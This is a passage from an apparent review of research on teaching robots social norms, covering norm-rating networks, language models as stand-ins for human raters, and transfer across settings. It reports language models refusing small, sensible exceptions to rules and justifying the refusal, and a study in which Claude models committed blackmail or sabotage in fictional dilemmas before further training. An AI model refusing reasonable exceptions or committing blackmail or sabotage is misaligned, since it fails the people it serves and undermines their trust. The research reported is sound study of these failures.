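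Forgetting is the average increase in RMSE on earlier locations after the network has trained on later ones. (The paper calls it backward transfer.)

Separating the views lowers the error by 0.01, which is less than the variation of 0.02 to 0.03 between test splits. Replay lowers it by 0.03 with either design. When the networks train on all six locations at once, separating the views doesn't lower the error at all. The whole-picture network also beats every outside competitor, so EDD's lead over them is not evidence for separating the views. The evidence is a little stronger for forgetting, which separating the views reduces by 0.02 both with and without replay.

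How people are separated from the environment matters about as much as whether they are separated at all. When Karpinski and colleagues covered people with their exact silhouettes instead of rectangles and decoys, the RMSE rose to 0.82, worse than using the whole picture. A person-shaped gap shows where someone stands, so the environment view still contained information about people. The order of the locations made little difference, with an RMSE between 0.78 and 0.80 for all five orders they tried.

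The separation is also slow. EDD needed about 7.5 seconds per image on the team's computer, nearly all of it for segmentation, while the whole-picture network needed less than a tenth of a second. In 7.5 seconds, people can sit down or start a conversation, so the prediction may no longer fit the scene.

With only three ratings per image, it is hard to tell good methods from slightly better ones. If the raters agreed about as much as those for MANNERS-DB, even a perfect prediction of the average opinion would correlate with three-person averages at only about 0.78 for mopping and 0.36 for carrying drinks. The mean over all nine actions would be about 0.55, which is what EDD achieved. This assumes that Karpinski and colleagues computed the correlation separately for each action, which their description leaves unclear. If they pooled the actions, the maximum possible correlation is higher,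 but a network could also raise its correlation just by predicting that people mind mopping more than carrying drinks.

### Retention, not transfer

Karpinski and colleagues split the images from each location into training and test sets, so they tested EDD only on rooms it had trained on. The experiment measures whether a robot remembers the ratings for a meeting room after moving on to a small office. It doesn't show what the robot would predict in a kitchen or a library. Karpiński claimed near "zero-shot" generalization to unseen environments in the master's thesis behind the project, *Informing Socially Appropriate Robot Behaviour under Data Distribution Shifts using Continual Learning* (2025), citing a forward-transfer score of 0.797. The 2026 paper doesn't report a forward-transfer score.

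The thesis also shows why a low error is not enough. Its version of EDD had a slightly lower RMSE than the later version (0.777 versus 0.783), but a correlation of only 0.285.

The study doesn't directly test its own example of the crowded living room and the crowded office. A direct test would require placing the same people in the same positions in both rooms and checking whether the predicted ratings change as people's ratings do. Karpinski and colleagues also don't report how EDD performs without the environment view, so it is unclear how much its predictions depend on the room.

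Real rooms would be harder for EDD. Karpinski and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested it on real images, where segmentation will make more mistakes. The pictures also show the robot from outside, while a robot's own camera records the room from where the robot stands and may miss people behind it.

Finally, the vision-language models' low correlations are weak evidence for Karpinski and colleagues' view that such models' general knowledge is not enough to judge social appropriateness. EDD had been trained on ratings from the same six locations, while the vision-language models had been given none, and the largest of them had only 3 billion parameters. Larger models seem to do better at this task. Doğan and colleagues gave language models the MannersDB+ scenes as text, using a method that Zhang and Soh (2023) had introduced for MANNERS-DB in *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot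 Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction*. The correlation with individual ratings was 0.15 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, 0.20 for one with 70 billion and 0.34 for GPT-4o.

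## Taking norms from pretrained language and vision models

Gunes's group trained its networks on a few thousand rated scenes, whereas large language models learn from vast amounts of text in which people complain about noisy neighbors, ask for etiquette advice and describe ordinary days at work. Some researchers therefore think these models have already learned everyday norms for almost any setting, so designers need human reports mainly to check and adjust the models' answers.

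*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* gives the common explanation that a model amounts to a "distilled form of crowdsourcing" because so many people have contributed to its training text. The paper assumes that the more often people endorse a statement in that text, the more likely a model is to accept it. Text may be especially useful for learning prohibitions, since people write about those who break them.

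### Language models against individual people

The strongest evidence comes from Strimling and colleagues, who treated each model as one more participant in their American survey. They gave it nearly the same wording as the human participants and asked it to estimate, to two decimals, the average rating that people in the United States would give. They asked five times for each of the 555 combinations and averaged the answers. They then measured how far each model and each person was, on average, from the mean human rating:

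| Model | Average error (0–9 scale) | People with a larger error | The same, with the model's estimates rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The last column is the fairer comparison because people could give only whole numbers. GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89 percent of the variation in the average ratings.

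However, the models estimated an average, while people gave their own ratings. Someone who hates phone calls on buses may know that most passengers don't mind them. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people's own ratings mostly reflect a shared norm, but they suggest that future studies also ask people to predict the average.

A single person's rating is also a poor estimate of an average. The survey's standard errors imply that ratings of the same combination typically had a standard deviation of about 2 points. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, the average rating from six or seven people would be about as accurate as GPT-4.5. That level of accuracy is still useful, since MannersDB+ has only about three raters per scene. But designers can improve a small survey by adding people, whereas asking a model more often removes only the random part of its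 error.

The models also tended to make the same mistakes. Correlations between pairs of models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, although perhaps 0.1 of this comes from sampling error in the human averages, which affects every model's score. All four models overrated kissing at the movies and underrated mumbling there. Strimling and colleagues suggest that films and books make kissing in a cinema seem more acceptable than it is. The models may also have reacted to the negative connotations of "mumbling," even though a low voice is the considerate way to talk during a film. Three of the four underrated reading in church, perhaps because they missed that it usually means reading hymns or prayers.

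The models did not share all of their largest errors. GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room 4.7 points too low, while the other models were within about a point of the human average. But on six of GPT-4.5's ten worst combinations, all four models erred in the same direction, so averaging several models would remove some errors and leave others.

A model with a low average error can still make very bad individual estimates. People rated the appropriateness of reading in class at 7.89 out of 9, but Claude Sonnet 4's estimate was 5.74 points too low and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 4.86. A robot that used either estimate would treat an ordinary classroom activity as inappropriate.

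### The same comparison in 90 societies

The models did much worse outside the American survey. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* repeated the comparison with individuals in 90 societies. On average, GPT-5 beat 55 percent of a society's respondents, GPT-5.4 beat 46 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat 58 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 beat 82 percent. The results varied widely between societies, with GPT-5.4, for example, beating 2 percent of respondents in one and 92 percent in another.

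Some of this error would be easy to correct. All four models rated behavior as less acceptable than people did, by 0.19 to 0.64 points on a scale from -2.5 to 2.5. Claude Opus 4.6, which beat the most people, had the smallest bias. Designers could measure the bias with a short local survey and then subtract it. The models were also good at ordering behaviors within a society, with average correlations of 0.83 to 0.87.

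The models' errors about differences between societies are harder to fix. The models estimated these differences at less than half their real size. For a given behavior and situation, their estimates correlated with the surveyed averages across societies at only 0.23 to 0.33. The models did best on kissing and flirting, possibly because people write more explicitly about cultural differences in behavior they find vulgar. They did poorly on ordinary behavior such as talking, which matters more for most robots.

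When the prompt named no society, three models gave estimates closest to their own estimates for the United States, and Claude Opus 4.6 gave estimates closest to its own for Australia. So a designer has to tell the model which community the robot will serve, and still needs local people to check the answers.

### From a model's answer to a robot's action

Doğan and colleagues obtained ratings with Zhang and Soh's method. A program describes the scene in words, including how many people are present and whether music is playing, and asks about one action at a time. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, so the program can take the probabilities of the five ratings, from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), and compute their weighted average:

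ŝ = 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + 3·p₃ + 4·p₄ + 5·p₅

Probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.25, for example, give a rating of 3.7.

The robot could then choose the action with the highest rating, but it needs a minimum rating because the best available action may still be unacceptable. *How Far Are VLMs from Privacy Awareness in the Physical World?* (2026), which compares models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro with human ratings, classifies actions that people rate at 4 or above as positive and those below 2 as negative. If a robot used similar cutoffs, small errors in the model's ratings would matter only for actions rated near a cutoff.

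A vision-language model can also stand in for human raters by choosing among options directly from an image. In *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (Fang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a robot computes three to six collision-free paths and draws them on its camera image. The model, which the researchers call a proxy for the average human, then describes each path, picks the one that best respects social norms and justifies its choice.

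GPT-4o was too slow to make choices while the robot moved, so the researchers used its choices in 4,851 images to train a smaller model, Qwen-2.5. The smaller model can therefore learn any mistakes that GPT-4o makes consistently. In tests in four kinds of situations with Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, the system spent the least time in people's personal space and never entered areas such as the space between people who were interacting. These tests measured intrusion, so they don't show whether people would have chosen the same paths.

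In *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) used a model instead of a human operator to judge whether someone wants a robot's service. They secretly steered a trash barrel on wheels around a university café, where it made 106 approaches, and then ran their system on the recordings. The vision-language model analyzes a two-second clip only when a simple detector notices that someone has shifted their gaze or that the robot has come within 1.2 meters of a person.

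The system analyzes each clip five times. If the answers disagree too much, the robot keeps signaling that it is available and waits for clearer evidence. The detector reduced the number of clips to analyze from 487 to 129. For comparison, two experienced operators labeled when the robot could decide and whether it should approach or leave. Their labels represent expert judgment, since nobody asked the café's customers what they had wanted.

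General-purpose models often need some training for such tasks. In *MAction-SocialNav* (2025), GPT-4o and a Claude model chose among six robot movements, such as turning left or stopping, without training on the task. Both did much worse than a model tuned for it.

### GRACE

Doğan and colleagues designed GRACE on the assumption that a language model's general knowledge is sufficient when people agree about a scene, but not when they disagree. A classifier first predicts whether people would agree. If it predicts agreement, GRACE uses the language model's ratings. Otherwise, it adjusts those ratings using a person's explanation, for example that a child is next to the robot.

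GRACE represents the explanation as seven numbers, for categories such as safety, crowding and the robot's distance from people. The number for distance is 1 if the person says the robot is far away, 0 if they say it is too close, and 0.5 if they don't mention distance. A network combines these numbers with the language model's ratings and learns to reproduce the ratings the person gave. It can also infer likely reasons from someone's ratings. For a scene with a person lying on a sofa, it inferred from the ratings alone that the person was not available.

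Doğan and colleagues compared GRACE with two simpler methods on the living-room scenes of MannersDB+:

| | RMSE | Correlation with individual ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 1.37 | 0.34 |
| Small network trained on scene features | 1.21 | 0.42 |
| GRACE with GPT-4o | 1.10 | 0.52 |

GPT-4o did worse than a small network trained on people's ratings of similar scenes. Its correlation of 0.34 is also far below what one might expect from the American survey, but the task was much harder. GPT-4o had to predict one person's rating instead of the average of about 40 people's ratings, and the scenes differed in details such as where people stood, not in whether they were in a church or a bar.

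Human ratings made GPT-4o's estimates much more useful. A network trained to correct the estimates using these ratings reached a correlation of 0.47, even without explanations. This figure excludes ratings that lacked a usable explanation, so it is not strictly comparable with those in the table. The result supports starting with a model's knowledge and adjusting it with human reports.

GRACE's further improvement from explanations is weaker evidence of what language models know. With explanations, GRACE did almost as well using initial ratings from the smaller Llama model (a correlation of 0.55) as using those from GPT-4o (0.57), although the Llama model's own ratings were much worse. Most of the useful information must therefore have come from the raters' own explanations and the training.

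GRACE also can't reliably determine when to ask for an explanation, because its classifiers are even worse at predicting disagreement on MannersDB+ (56 percent at best) than on MANNERS-DB.

### Newer models and companion robots

Models newer than GPT-4o seem fairly good at choosing actions for a robot. In *InterSocialBench*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) at Xdream Robotics tested seven, including GPT-5.6-sol, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek v4-pro. They wrote 210 household scenarios in which a companion robot could, for example, comfort someone, stay quietly nearby or go and recharge. One hundred people each read 40 scenarios, marked actions as appropriate or inappropriate and chose the one the robot should give the highest priority.

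The models answered each scenario under 16 different personality descriptions, and the researchers counted the answers as votes:

| | Matched the person's first choice | Person marked it appropriate | Person marked it inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 10.3% | 48.4% | 37.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41.0% | 81.5% | 11.7% |
| All seven models together | 39.8% | 82.2% | 12.0% |

A match rate of 41 percent is better than it looks, because people disagreed with one another and a robot that gave everyone the same answer could have matched at most 49.1 percent of their first choices. Also, 56 of 99 people chose a different action when they saw one scenario a second time. Still, more than one in nine of GPT-5.6-sol's choices were actions that the person had marked as inappropriate.

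### Objections to relying on pretrained models

Models may have seen the survey results in their training data. Strimling and colleagues do not report testing for this, even though their survey builds on one from 1974. But a model that had memorized the averages would not be almost 6 points off on reading in class. Xu and colleagues wrote their scenarios for a benchmark that came out after the models they tested, so GPT-5.6-sol's results are unlikely to come from memorized answers.

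Another objection is that estimating an average hides disagreement. Asking a model to play different people doesn't fully solve this. In samples of equal size, people chose an average of 4.68 different actions per scenario, while the models averaged between 2.06 and 3.46, even though they played 16 personalities. The average hides little disagreement when nearly everyone shares a norm, such as not shouting in a library. Where people disagree, a robot could start from a model's estimate and then learn how its own users differ, much as the recommender system of Ozbey and colleagues does.

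It is also unclear whether norms for people apply to robots. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) tested this with a game in which one player decides how to split money with another. Participants considered the same split the most appropriate whether a person or a language model made the decision, but they generally rated the model's decisions as less appropriate. In *Exploring LLM-generated Culture-specific Affective Human-Robot Tactile Interaction* (2025), participants found many of the touches a language model suggested too intimate or unnatural, and they were especially uneasy about a robot touching them.

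Designers can ask a model specifically about robots, as Doğan and colleagues did by naming the type of robot in the prompt. But people have written far less about how robots should behave than about how people should, so models have less to learn from. Human ratings are probably most valuable for actions such as touch, where a robot's body or status affects what is appropriate.

The most serious objection for robotics is that a written description gives the model context that a robot would have to recognize for itself. The phrase "reading in church", for example, names the setting and the activity. Doğan and colleagues' descriptions include details taken directly from the simulation, and Xu and colleagues' scenarios state what the user is doing and what the robot must do next. Good results on such tests show that a model can find the norm when it is given the context.

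Results are mixed on whether vision-language models can recognize the context themselves, as is often argued. The systems for choosing paths and approaching café customers work from real camera images, but the small models that Karpinski and colleagues tested on synthetic rooms did poorly. Larger models don't always benefit from images. In preliminary results from *Evaluating Social Reasoning in Embodied Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemini Robotics-ER scored 0.382 at identifying social attributes of interactions from text alone, and 0.342 with video frames added. Adding video raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 0.41 to 0.42. Even a model that recognizes the context and can state the norm may fail to apply it when planning, a problem that *NormAct* examines.

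## The objection that norms depend on purposes a scene does not show

People in a checkout line wait their turn, and a survey about grocery stores would probably record this as a norm. But anyone who keeps waiting when the fire alarm goes off has misunderstood what the line is for. Arnold and Scheutz (2023) use cases like this in their *AI Magazine* article, *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, to argue that a robot can't learn norms just by matching situations to approved actions, because people also know what a norm is for. Scheutz had earlier worked on the survey and learning algorithm of Sarathy and colleagues, so this criticism comes from someone who has worked in the field.

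### The spirit of a norm

By the "spirit" of a norm, Arnold and Scheutz mean the mostly unstated assumptions about what matters most in it, which people rely on when circumstances change. Most of these examples are theirs:

| Norm | Circumstance | What people expect |
|---|---|---|
| Wait in the checkout line | The fire alarm goes off | Everyone leaves |
| Keep quiet in the library | Medics are treating someone | The medics talk as they need to |
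| Tell no crude jokes in a school | Two workers are repairing it during the summer | The jokes may be acceptable |
| Pay before leaving the store | A clerk has set up a checkout counter outside | Customers walk out and pay there |
| Bring at most 12 items to this register | A customer brings 12 giant cases of bottles | The customer uses another register |

The fire alarm suspends a norm, the outdoor counter relaxes one, and the cases of bottles show that a norm can forbid behavior its wording allows.

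An emergency can also make the same norm apply across different settings. If the medics carry their patient out through an office and a bookstore, people in all three places should let them work, although these places otherwise have different norms. But an electrician making a critical repair in the utility room should keep working. A robot that looks up norms by the name of the room would need a separate entry for each of these cases.

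Robots already face such problems. In Pittsburgh, a delivery robot waiting for a traffic light stopped in a curb cut, the ramp between sidewalk and street, and blocked a wheelchair user who was trying to cross. The robot was right to wait, but people expect anyone waiting there to make room for someone who has no other way through. Similarly, a hospital robot that politely stops in a busy hallway to answer a visitor gets in everyone else's way.

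### The steps of the argument

The argument has roughly five steps:

1. A norm has a purpose, usually unstated, which determines when the norm lapses, bends or extends.
2. Nobody can list all the circumstances in which this happens, and they need not have any visible feature in common.
3. A verdict on an action, whether a rating, a yes or no, or a reprimand, doesn't include the purpose, so the same verdicts fit many purposes.
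4. A learner that only matches features to verdicts can't tell which purpose is the right one, so it can't reliably extend the norm to new circumstances.
5. A robot therefore also needs explicit norms and reasons, which people can question and correct.

Arnold and Scheutz direct much of their criticism at robots that learn from rewards or from watching people. Part of it doesn't apply to surveys, because respondents state directly what they consider forbidden. But a survey about pictures of ordinary libraries contains no answers about libraries on fire. The robot's measure of uncertainty wouldn't reflect this gap, because the interval stored under "library" stays the same when the building catches fire.

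An experiment by Anthropic illustrates how the same verdicts can fit different purposes. The researchers first trained two language models on documents that explained the same cheese preferences differently, by affordability for one model and by the value of American products for the other. The researchers then trained both models on identical examples of those preferences. Each model generalized in line with the explanation in its own documents.

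This result also shows a way around the fourth step. A network trained only on survey answers has only the verdicts to learn from, whereas a pretrained language model's training text probably included many explanations of why libraries are quiet. The argument is therefore much stronger against the rating networks of Gunes's group than against GRACE or other systems built on language models.

The objection also applies to explicit lists of norms. Arnold and Scheutz write out a norm for giving directions, roughly that someone who knows the way should tell a person who asks. They add the condition that the situation is normal, and the word "normal" stands in for a list of exceptions that nobody can complete. The situation isn't normal, for example, if the person asking is a robber on the run, or if the conversation takes place in a theater during a show.

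In their own proposal, the robot learns to recognize contexts, learns explicit norms for each one, and learns which norms to follow when they conflict. It then learns the best action, which is the only one of these problems they consider solved. Surveys mainly help with learning the explicit norms.

### Reported norms that a robot perhaps should not follow

A robot might also learn exactly what people report and still behave badly. Arnold and Scheutz respond briefly to the philosophers Coggins and Steinert, who list seven troubles with norm-compliant robots. Four of these apply directly to robots trained on surveys.

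Asking people about norms can bias a robot toward the norms of those who answer. A receptionist robot in Western Europe might learn that visitors should uncover their faces indoors. If few respondents know anyone who wears a face veil, nobody may mention the exception, and the robot will insult some Muslim women. NormBank may have a similar bias, because all its annotators lived in the United States.

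Surveys can also produce a tyranny of the majority. If 51 percent of respondents favor a norm, a robot that follows the majority will behave wrongly according to the other 49 percent. Even a norm with a larger majority can be unfair. White Americans once widely supported racial segregation, and a survey of them would have shown strong support for its norms.

Norms can also become outdated, sometimes within weeks, as handshakes did in early 2020. A robot that keeps learning may adapt too slowly or too quickly, because the first people to abandon a norm look like people violating it. Suppose 30 people tell a robot that one should shake hands, and everyone after them says one should not. If the algorithm of Sarathy and colleagues gives each new answer a weight of 1/30, the evidence against handshakes outweighs the evidence for them only after 15 such answers. With a weight of 0.1 it takes seven,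 but seven unusual respondents in a row could then overturn a norm that everyone else holds.

People may misjudge what others accept, which social scientists call pluralistic ignorance. Many American college students who disliked heavy drinking believed they were unusual, and drank to fit in. In the 1970s, white Americans overestimated how many other white people supported strict segregation. Where people misjudge each other like this, survey respondents may report a norm that most of them privately reject. A robot that follows the norm then makes it look even more popular, which could affect the next survey.

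Such a rule can still be a norm under Malle and colleagues' definition, since people follow it and appear to demand it of each other. The survey is then accurate, but the robot helps preserve a rule few people want. Asking people what one is allowed to do shows what they believe the rule is, while an anonymous question about their own opinion might reveal that they dislike it. A survey that asked both could detect pluralistic ignorance by comparing the answers.

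### A robot has to get its conduct from somewhere

Arnold and Scheutz reply that people who want to change norms often rely on other norms to do so. They also argue that robots can't avoid norms once they share a space with people. A delivery robot without norms would still have to stop somewhere at the crosswalk, and people would still judge where it stopped. Leaving norms out would also make the robot's behavior harder to criticize, because critics would have no explicit rule to point to. Coggins and Steinert don't want researchers to give up on norm-compliant robots either. They recommend involving users and marginalized groups in the design, and asking people whether they really endorse a norm.

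Outdated norms are the easiest of the four problems to address, since people on site can correct the robot. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamic Social Norms* (Olson and Salas-Damian, 2025) presents a planner that works with norms that change over time, but the robot still has to find out that a norm has changed.

Olson proposes "moral guard rails" against unjust norms. A robot needs people's testimony to keep up with changing norms, but Olson thinks it should grasp some basic moral norms without that testimony. Otherwise, it behaves ethically only if it happens to learn from ethical people. Guard rails could stop a robot from learning segregation, but they wouldn't help much with handshakes or drinking. Someone also has to choose the guard rails for everyone else, and Coggins and Steinert count such paternalism among the seven troubles they identify.

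### Teaching robots the reasons

Updates and guard rails don't give a robot the purpose of a norm. Designers could instead collect explanations along with ratings, as Doğan and colleagues did for GRACE. This works less well for norms that people find hard to put into words. One such norm, which mobile robots need all the time, is how close to stand to someone in a conversation. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) notes that some people would sooner show this distance with a gesture than describe it.

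Language models can give fluent reasons that don't always improve their decisions. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) presented 303 Americans and 13 models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, with ten everyday policies and exceptions of various sizes. When a friend who needed flour for a birthday cake had said not to pay more than $10, and the flour cost $10.01, 92.3 percent of the people would buy it. To help someone who had fainted, 83.3 percent would drive through a red light. The models refused most exceptions, however small.

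When the researchers told GPT-4o to consider the consequences, it still refused to buy the flour. Its output justified the literal reading of the limit by supplying a purpose for it, on the grounds that the extra cent might upset the friend and that keeping to the budget maintained trust.

Further training on people's answers made the models more flexible. The table shows the average gap between the models' refusal rates and people's, in percentage points:

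| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Trained on yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Trained on answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Trained on explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

GPT-4o improved more with 50 explanations per scenario than with 303 bare answers, while Gemini did slightly better with bare answers. The last row counts against the critics, because models that had learned about exceptions in one scenario also became more flexible in others, so they did not need to be taught every exception separately.

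In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude models not to commit blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas. Examples of good conduct alone reduced misconduct from 22 to 15 percent, while adding ethical reasoning to the examples reduced it to about 3 percent. But they warn that a model may memorize a document about its principles without internalizing them.

### Whether stated reasons answer the objection

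The best evidence that models can use a norm's purpose comes from *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025). They asked people and models whether someone had broken a rule, including in cases where the rule's wording and purpose conflict. In one case, a restaurant bans dogs so that unruly pets won't disturb the customers. A blind man's well-trained guide dog violates only the wording, and a naughty pet monkey violates only the purpose. The models considered both wording and purpose, much as people did.

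The models also did so in new cases that were not online when their training data ended. Both people and models gave the wording less weight in these cases than in the published ones. The researchers had not expected this difference, so the models can't simply have been repeating published results.

However, the researchers stated each rule's purpose, whereas a robot at the restaurant door might see only a sign saying "No dogs." GPT-4o, which was tested in both studies, took a purpose into account when the researchers stated one, but wouldn't overspend by even a cent when the friend had given no reason for the limit. The comparison is only suggestive, because GPT-4o had to judge whether someone had broken a rule in one study and decide what to do in the other.

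Nunes and colleagues found few mentions of a rule's purpose in a small sample of the models' written reasoning, even though purpose affected the models' verdicts. A model can therefore use a purpose without mentioning it. It can also mention one without becoming any more flexible, as GPT-4o did in its answer about the flour. This gives some support to Scheutz and Little's argument that agents without explicit norms can't genuinely explain their actions.

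In *EgoNormia*, Rezaei, Fu and colleagues (2025) showed models video filmed from one person's viewpoint and asked them to choose that person's most appropriate next action and the best justification for it. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both right 53.7 percent of the time, compared with 92.4 percent for people. It chose the right action 58.9 percent of the time, so when its action was right, its justification was also right in about nine cases out of ten. But the researchers had written a matching justification for each action, so a model could often find the right justification by picking the one that matched its chosen action.

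A pilot test for *EgoGapBench* (2026) suggests that models answer some of these questions by choosing the option that matches what they see. The test added an option to each question. One model answered 62.6 percent of the questions correctly when the added option was an action from an unrelated video, but 32.4 percent when it was an action visible in the same video. In the second case, the model chose the visible action about half the time.

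Current models can often say what a norm is for, but this does not fully answer the objection, because a robot has to work out the purpose without a prompt and then change its behavior accordingly.

### A robot that keeps quiet during a fire

If a robot detected a fire in a library and stayed silent, even though it could explain why libraries are quiet, its failure would support the critics. Otherwise, it might have stayed silent because its sensors missed the fire or because it didn't know the purpose of the norm.

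One such test would be too easy to pass, because a designer could add a rule about fires. The robot should also face exceptions it was never taught, such as a medic calling out for directions, and situations that only look like exceptions, such as a technician testing the alarm after posting a notice. Arnold and Scheutz also worry about people who invent excuses, so the test might include a student who falsely claims a loud phone call is an emergency. If the critics are right, a robot will keep failing new cases like these no matter how many ordinary cases it has learned. If training about fires also helps it respond to the medic and ignore the alarm test, it has learned something about the purpose of silence.

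*LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the closest existing test. In it, models control a robot in simulated homes. In one episode, a young child mistakes a cup of wine for juice and asks for some. A robot that only refuses fails, because the child can still reach the cup. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 86 percent of the safety episodes, the highest score, and GPT-6 Astra passed 78 percent. The most common failure was trying to handle an emergency beyond the robot's abilities without calling a responsible adult. Unlike the silent robot in the library, these robots responded to the emergency, but their response left people in danger.

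Kim and colleagues also reversed some of a family's stated norms, for example by having the robot serve children before elders. Of 57 passes under the original norms, 56 remained passes under the reversed ones. Models can therefore follow a stated norm even when it contradicts custom. To test whether models also set a norm aside when they should, the researchers would need episodes in which following it defeats its purpose.

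## Whether norms carry over to settings no survey covered

People can report on only a limited number of settings, so a robot will eventually enter one that no respondent has judged. For example, a hospital might lend a museum a robot that knows only the norms of wards and hallways. The robot may know that it is in a museum and recognize the guards, paintings and visitors, but it has no reports from people about what is allowed there. Transfer to an unsurveyed setting means predicting its norm set without such reports.

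Two easier tasks resemble carrying norms over to a setting no survey covered. A robot that recognizes a second library and applies its stored library norms is handling a new example of a known setting. A robot that asks visitors about the museum is learning the setting from fresh labels, as Ayub and Wagner's Pepper did in each new kind of place and as Karpinski and colleagues' networks did when trained on six locations in sequence.

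In the explicit lists of Sarathy and colleagues, every norm of an unsurveyed setting has the interval [0, 1]. This correctly represents complete uncertainty, but it doesn't help a robot decide what to do. To make a prediction, the robot could average over all the settings it knows or copy the norms of the most similar one. It could also reuse norms tied to roles and objects, or judge each action by qualities such as how noisy it is.

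### Two rooms and four actions

A simple way to combine known settings is an additive model, which gives each action and each setting a single number:

r(a, s) = m + A_a + S_s

Here r is the predicted endorsement rate for action a in setting s, and m is the overall average. A_a measures how much more acceptable the action is than others, and S_s measures how much more permissive the setting is than others. The model assumes that moving from one setting to another changes every action's rate by the same amount.

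The endorsement rates from the library and the boardroom show what happens when this assumption fails:

| Action | Library: people | Library: model | Boardroom: people | Boardroom: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking | 0.42 | 0.715 | 1.00 | 0.705 |
| Walking | 0.91 | 0.620 | 0.32 | 0.610 |
| Reading | 1.00 | 0.970 | 0.93 | 0.960 |
| Listening | 0.96 | 0.985 | 1.00 | 0.975 |

The four rates average 0.8225 in the library and 0.8125 in the boardroom, so the setting effects are only +0.005 and −0.005. Talking averages 0.71 across the two rooms, so the model predicts about 0.71 in both. If a robot treats an action as permitted when the rate is above one half, the model gives the right answer in six of eight cases. It is wrong about talking in the library and walking in the boardroom, the only two cases that most people did not accept.

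The interaction is the part of a rate that remains after subtracting both effects, and it is specific to one pairing of action and setting. In this example, it accounts for 63 percent of the variation in the eight rates. Differences between actions account for nearly all the rest.

A real robot would do even worse, because the model in the table was fitted to all eight rates, including the ones it was supposed to predict. Suppose nobody had asked about talking in the library. For the other three actions, the library's rates average 0.21 higher than the boardroom's, so the model would add 0.21 to the boardroom's rate for talking and predict 1.21. The true rate is 0.42, and no rate can exceed 1. With no boardroom data, a robot that copied the library's rates would be off by 0.32 on average. If it instead guessed the library's average of 0.82 for every action, it would be off by 0.24 on average.

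Sarathy and colleagues picked actions whose rates differed between the two rooms, because they were testing whether their algorithm could keep the settings apart. The example therefore shows how an additive model can fail, but not how often it does.

### Ratings of many behaviors in many situations

In *Behavioral appropriateness and situational constraint as dimensions of social behavior* (Price and Bouffard, 1974), 52 undergraduates judged 15 behaviors in each of 15 situations. The behavior, the situation and the interaction between them each accounted for a substantial share of the variation in judgments. Price and Bouffard called the behavior's part "behavioral appropriateness" and the situation's part "situational constraint." An additive model captures these two parts but not the interaction.

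Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova (2023), in *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States*, extended the survey to 37 behaviors in the same 15 situations, producing the American ratings on which Strimling and colleagues tested language models. Eriksson and colleagues argued that overall appropriateness is a property of the behavior itself, so the choice of situations in a survey should hardly matter. To test this, they randomly split the situations into groups of seven and eight and computed each behavior's average rating in both groups. The two sets of averages correlated at between 0.83 and 0.92 in four splits, and never below 0.71 in a hundred more.

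So a behavior's average carries over well from one group of settings to another. But a robot enters one setting at a time, and averaging over seven or eight cancels much of the interaction. The same results allow a rough estimate for a single setting. Let V be the variance of the behaviors' true averages and W the variance of their deviations from those averages in single settings. If the deviations in different settings are unrelated, the correlation between averages over two groups of n settings is

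V / (V + W/n)

With n at about 7.5, a correlation of 0.83 implies that W is about 1.5 times V, and a correlation of 0.92 implies that it is about 0.65 times V. The average over 14 settings would then correlate with the ratings in a fifteenth at

V / √((V + W/14) · (V + W))

This comes to between 0.60 and 0.76, so the averages would account for between a third and three fifths of the differences among behaviors in the new setting.

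Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova also cite Price and Bouffard for the view that a situation's effect is "relatively constant across different behaviors." This view is hard to reconcile with the substantial interaction in the 1974 ratings or with the estimate above.

Even a good correlation wouldn't give the robot a cutoff between acceptable and unacceptable behavior. It might infer from the averages that eating is more acceptable than singing in most places, but it couldn't tell whether a museum is strict enough to rule out both. That depends on the museum's situational constraint, which the robot can't compute without ratings of behavior there.

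The choice of behaviors also makes transfer more likely. Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova included only behaviors that people can perform almost anywhere, and left out clearly obligatory ones. Their results therefore provide little evidence about prescriptions or about actions tied to one kind of place, such as checking out a book.

### Which types of norm recur

The survey by Malle and colleagues covers prescriptions, which seem to carry over least well. They recurred across the eight scenes much less often than prohibitions did, and people accepted only about half of those imported from other scenes, compared with about two thirds of permissions and prohibitions. A robot that assumed an action allowed in one scene was also allowed in another would therefore be right about two times in three.

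That figure is probably too high for permissions in general, because Malle and colleagues left out imported norms that would have been absurd in the new scene, such as checking out books in a public bathroom. The rule is also least reliable in restrictive places such as the library, where a robot most needs to be careful.

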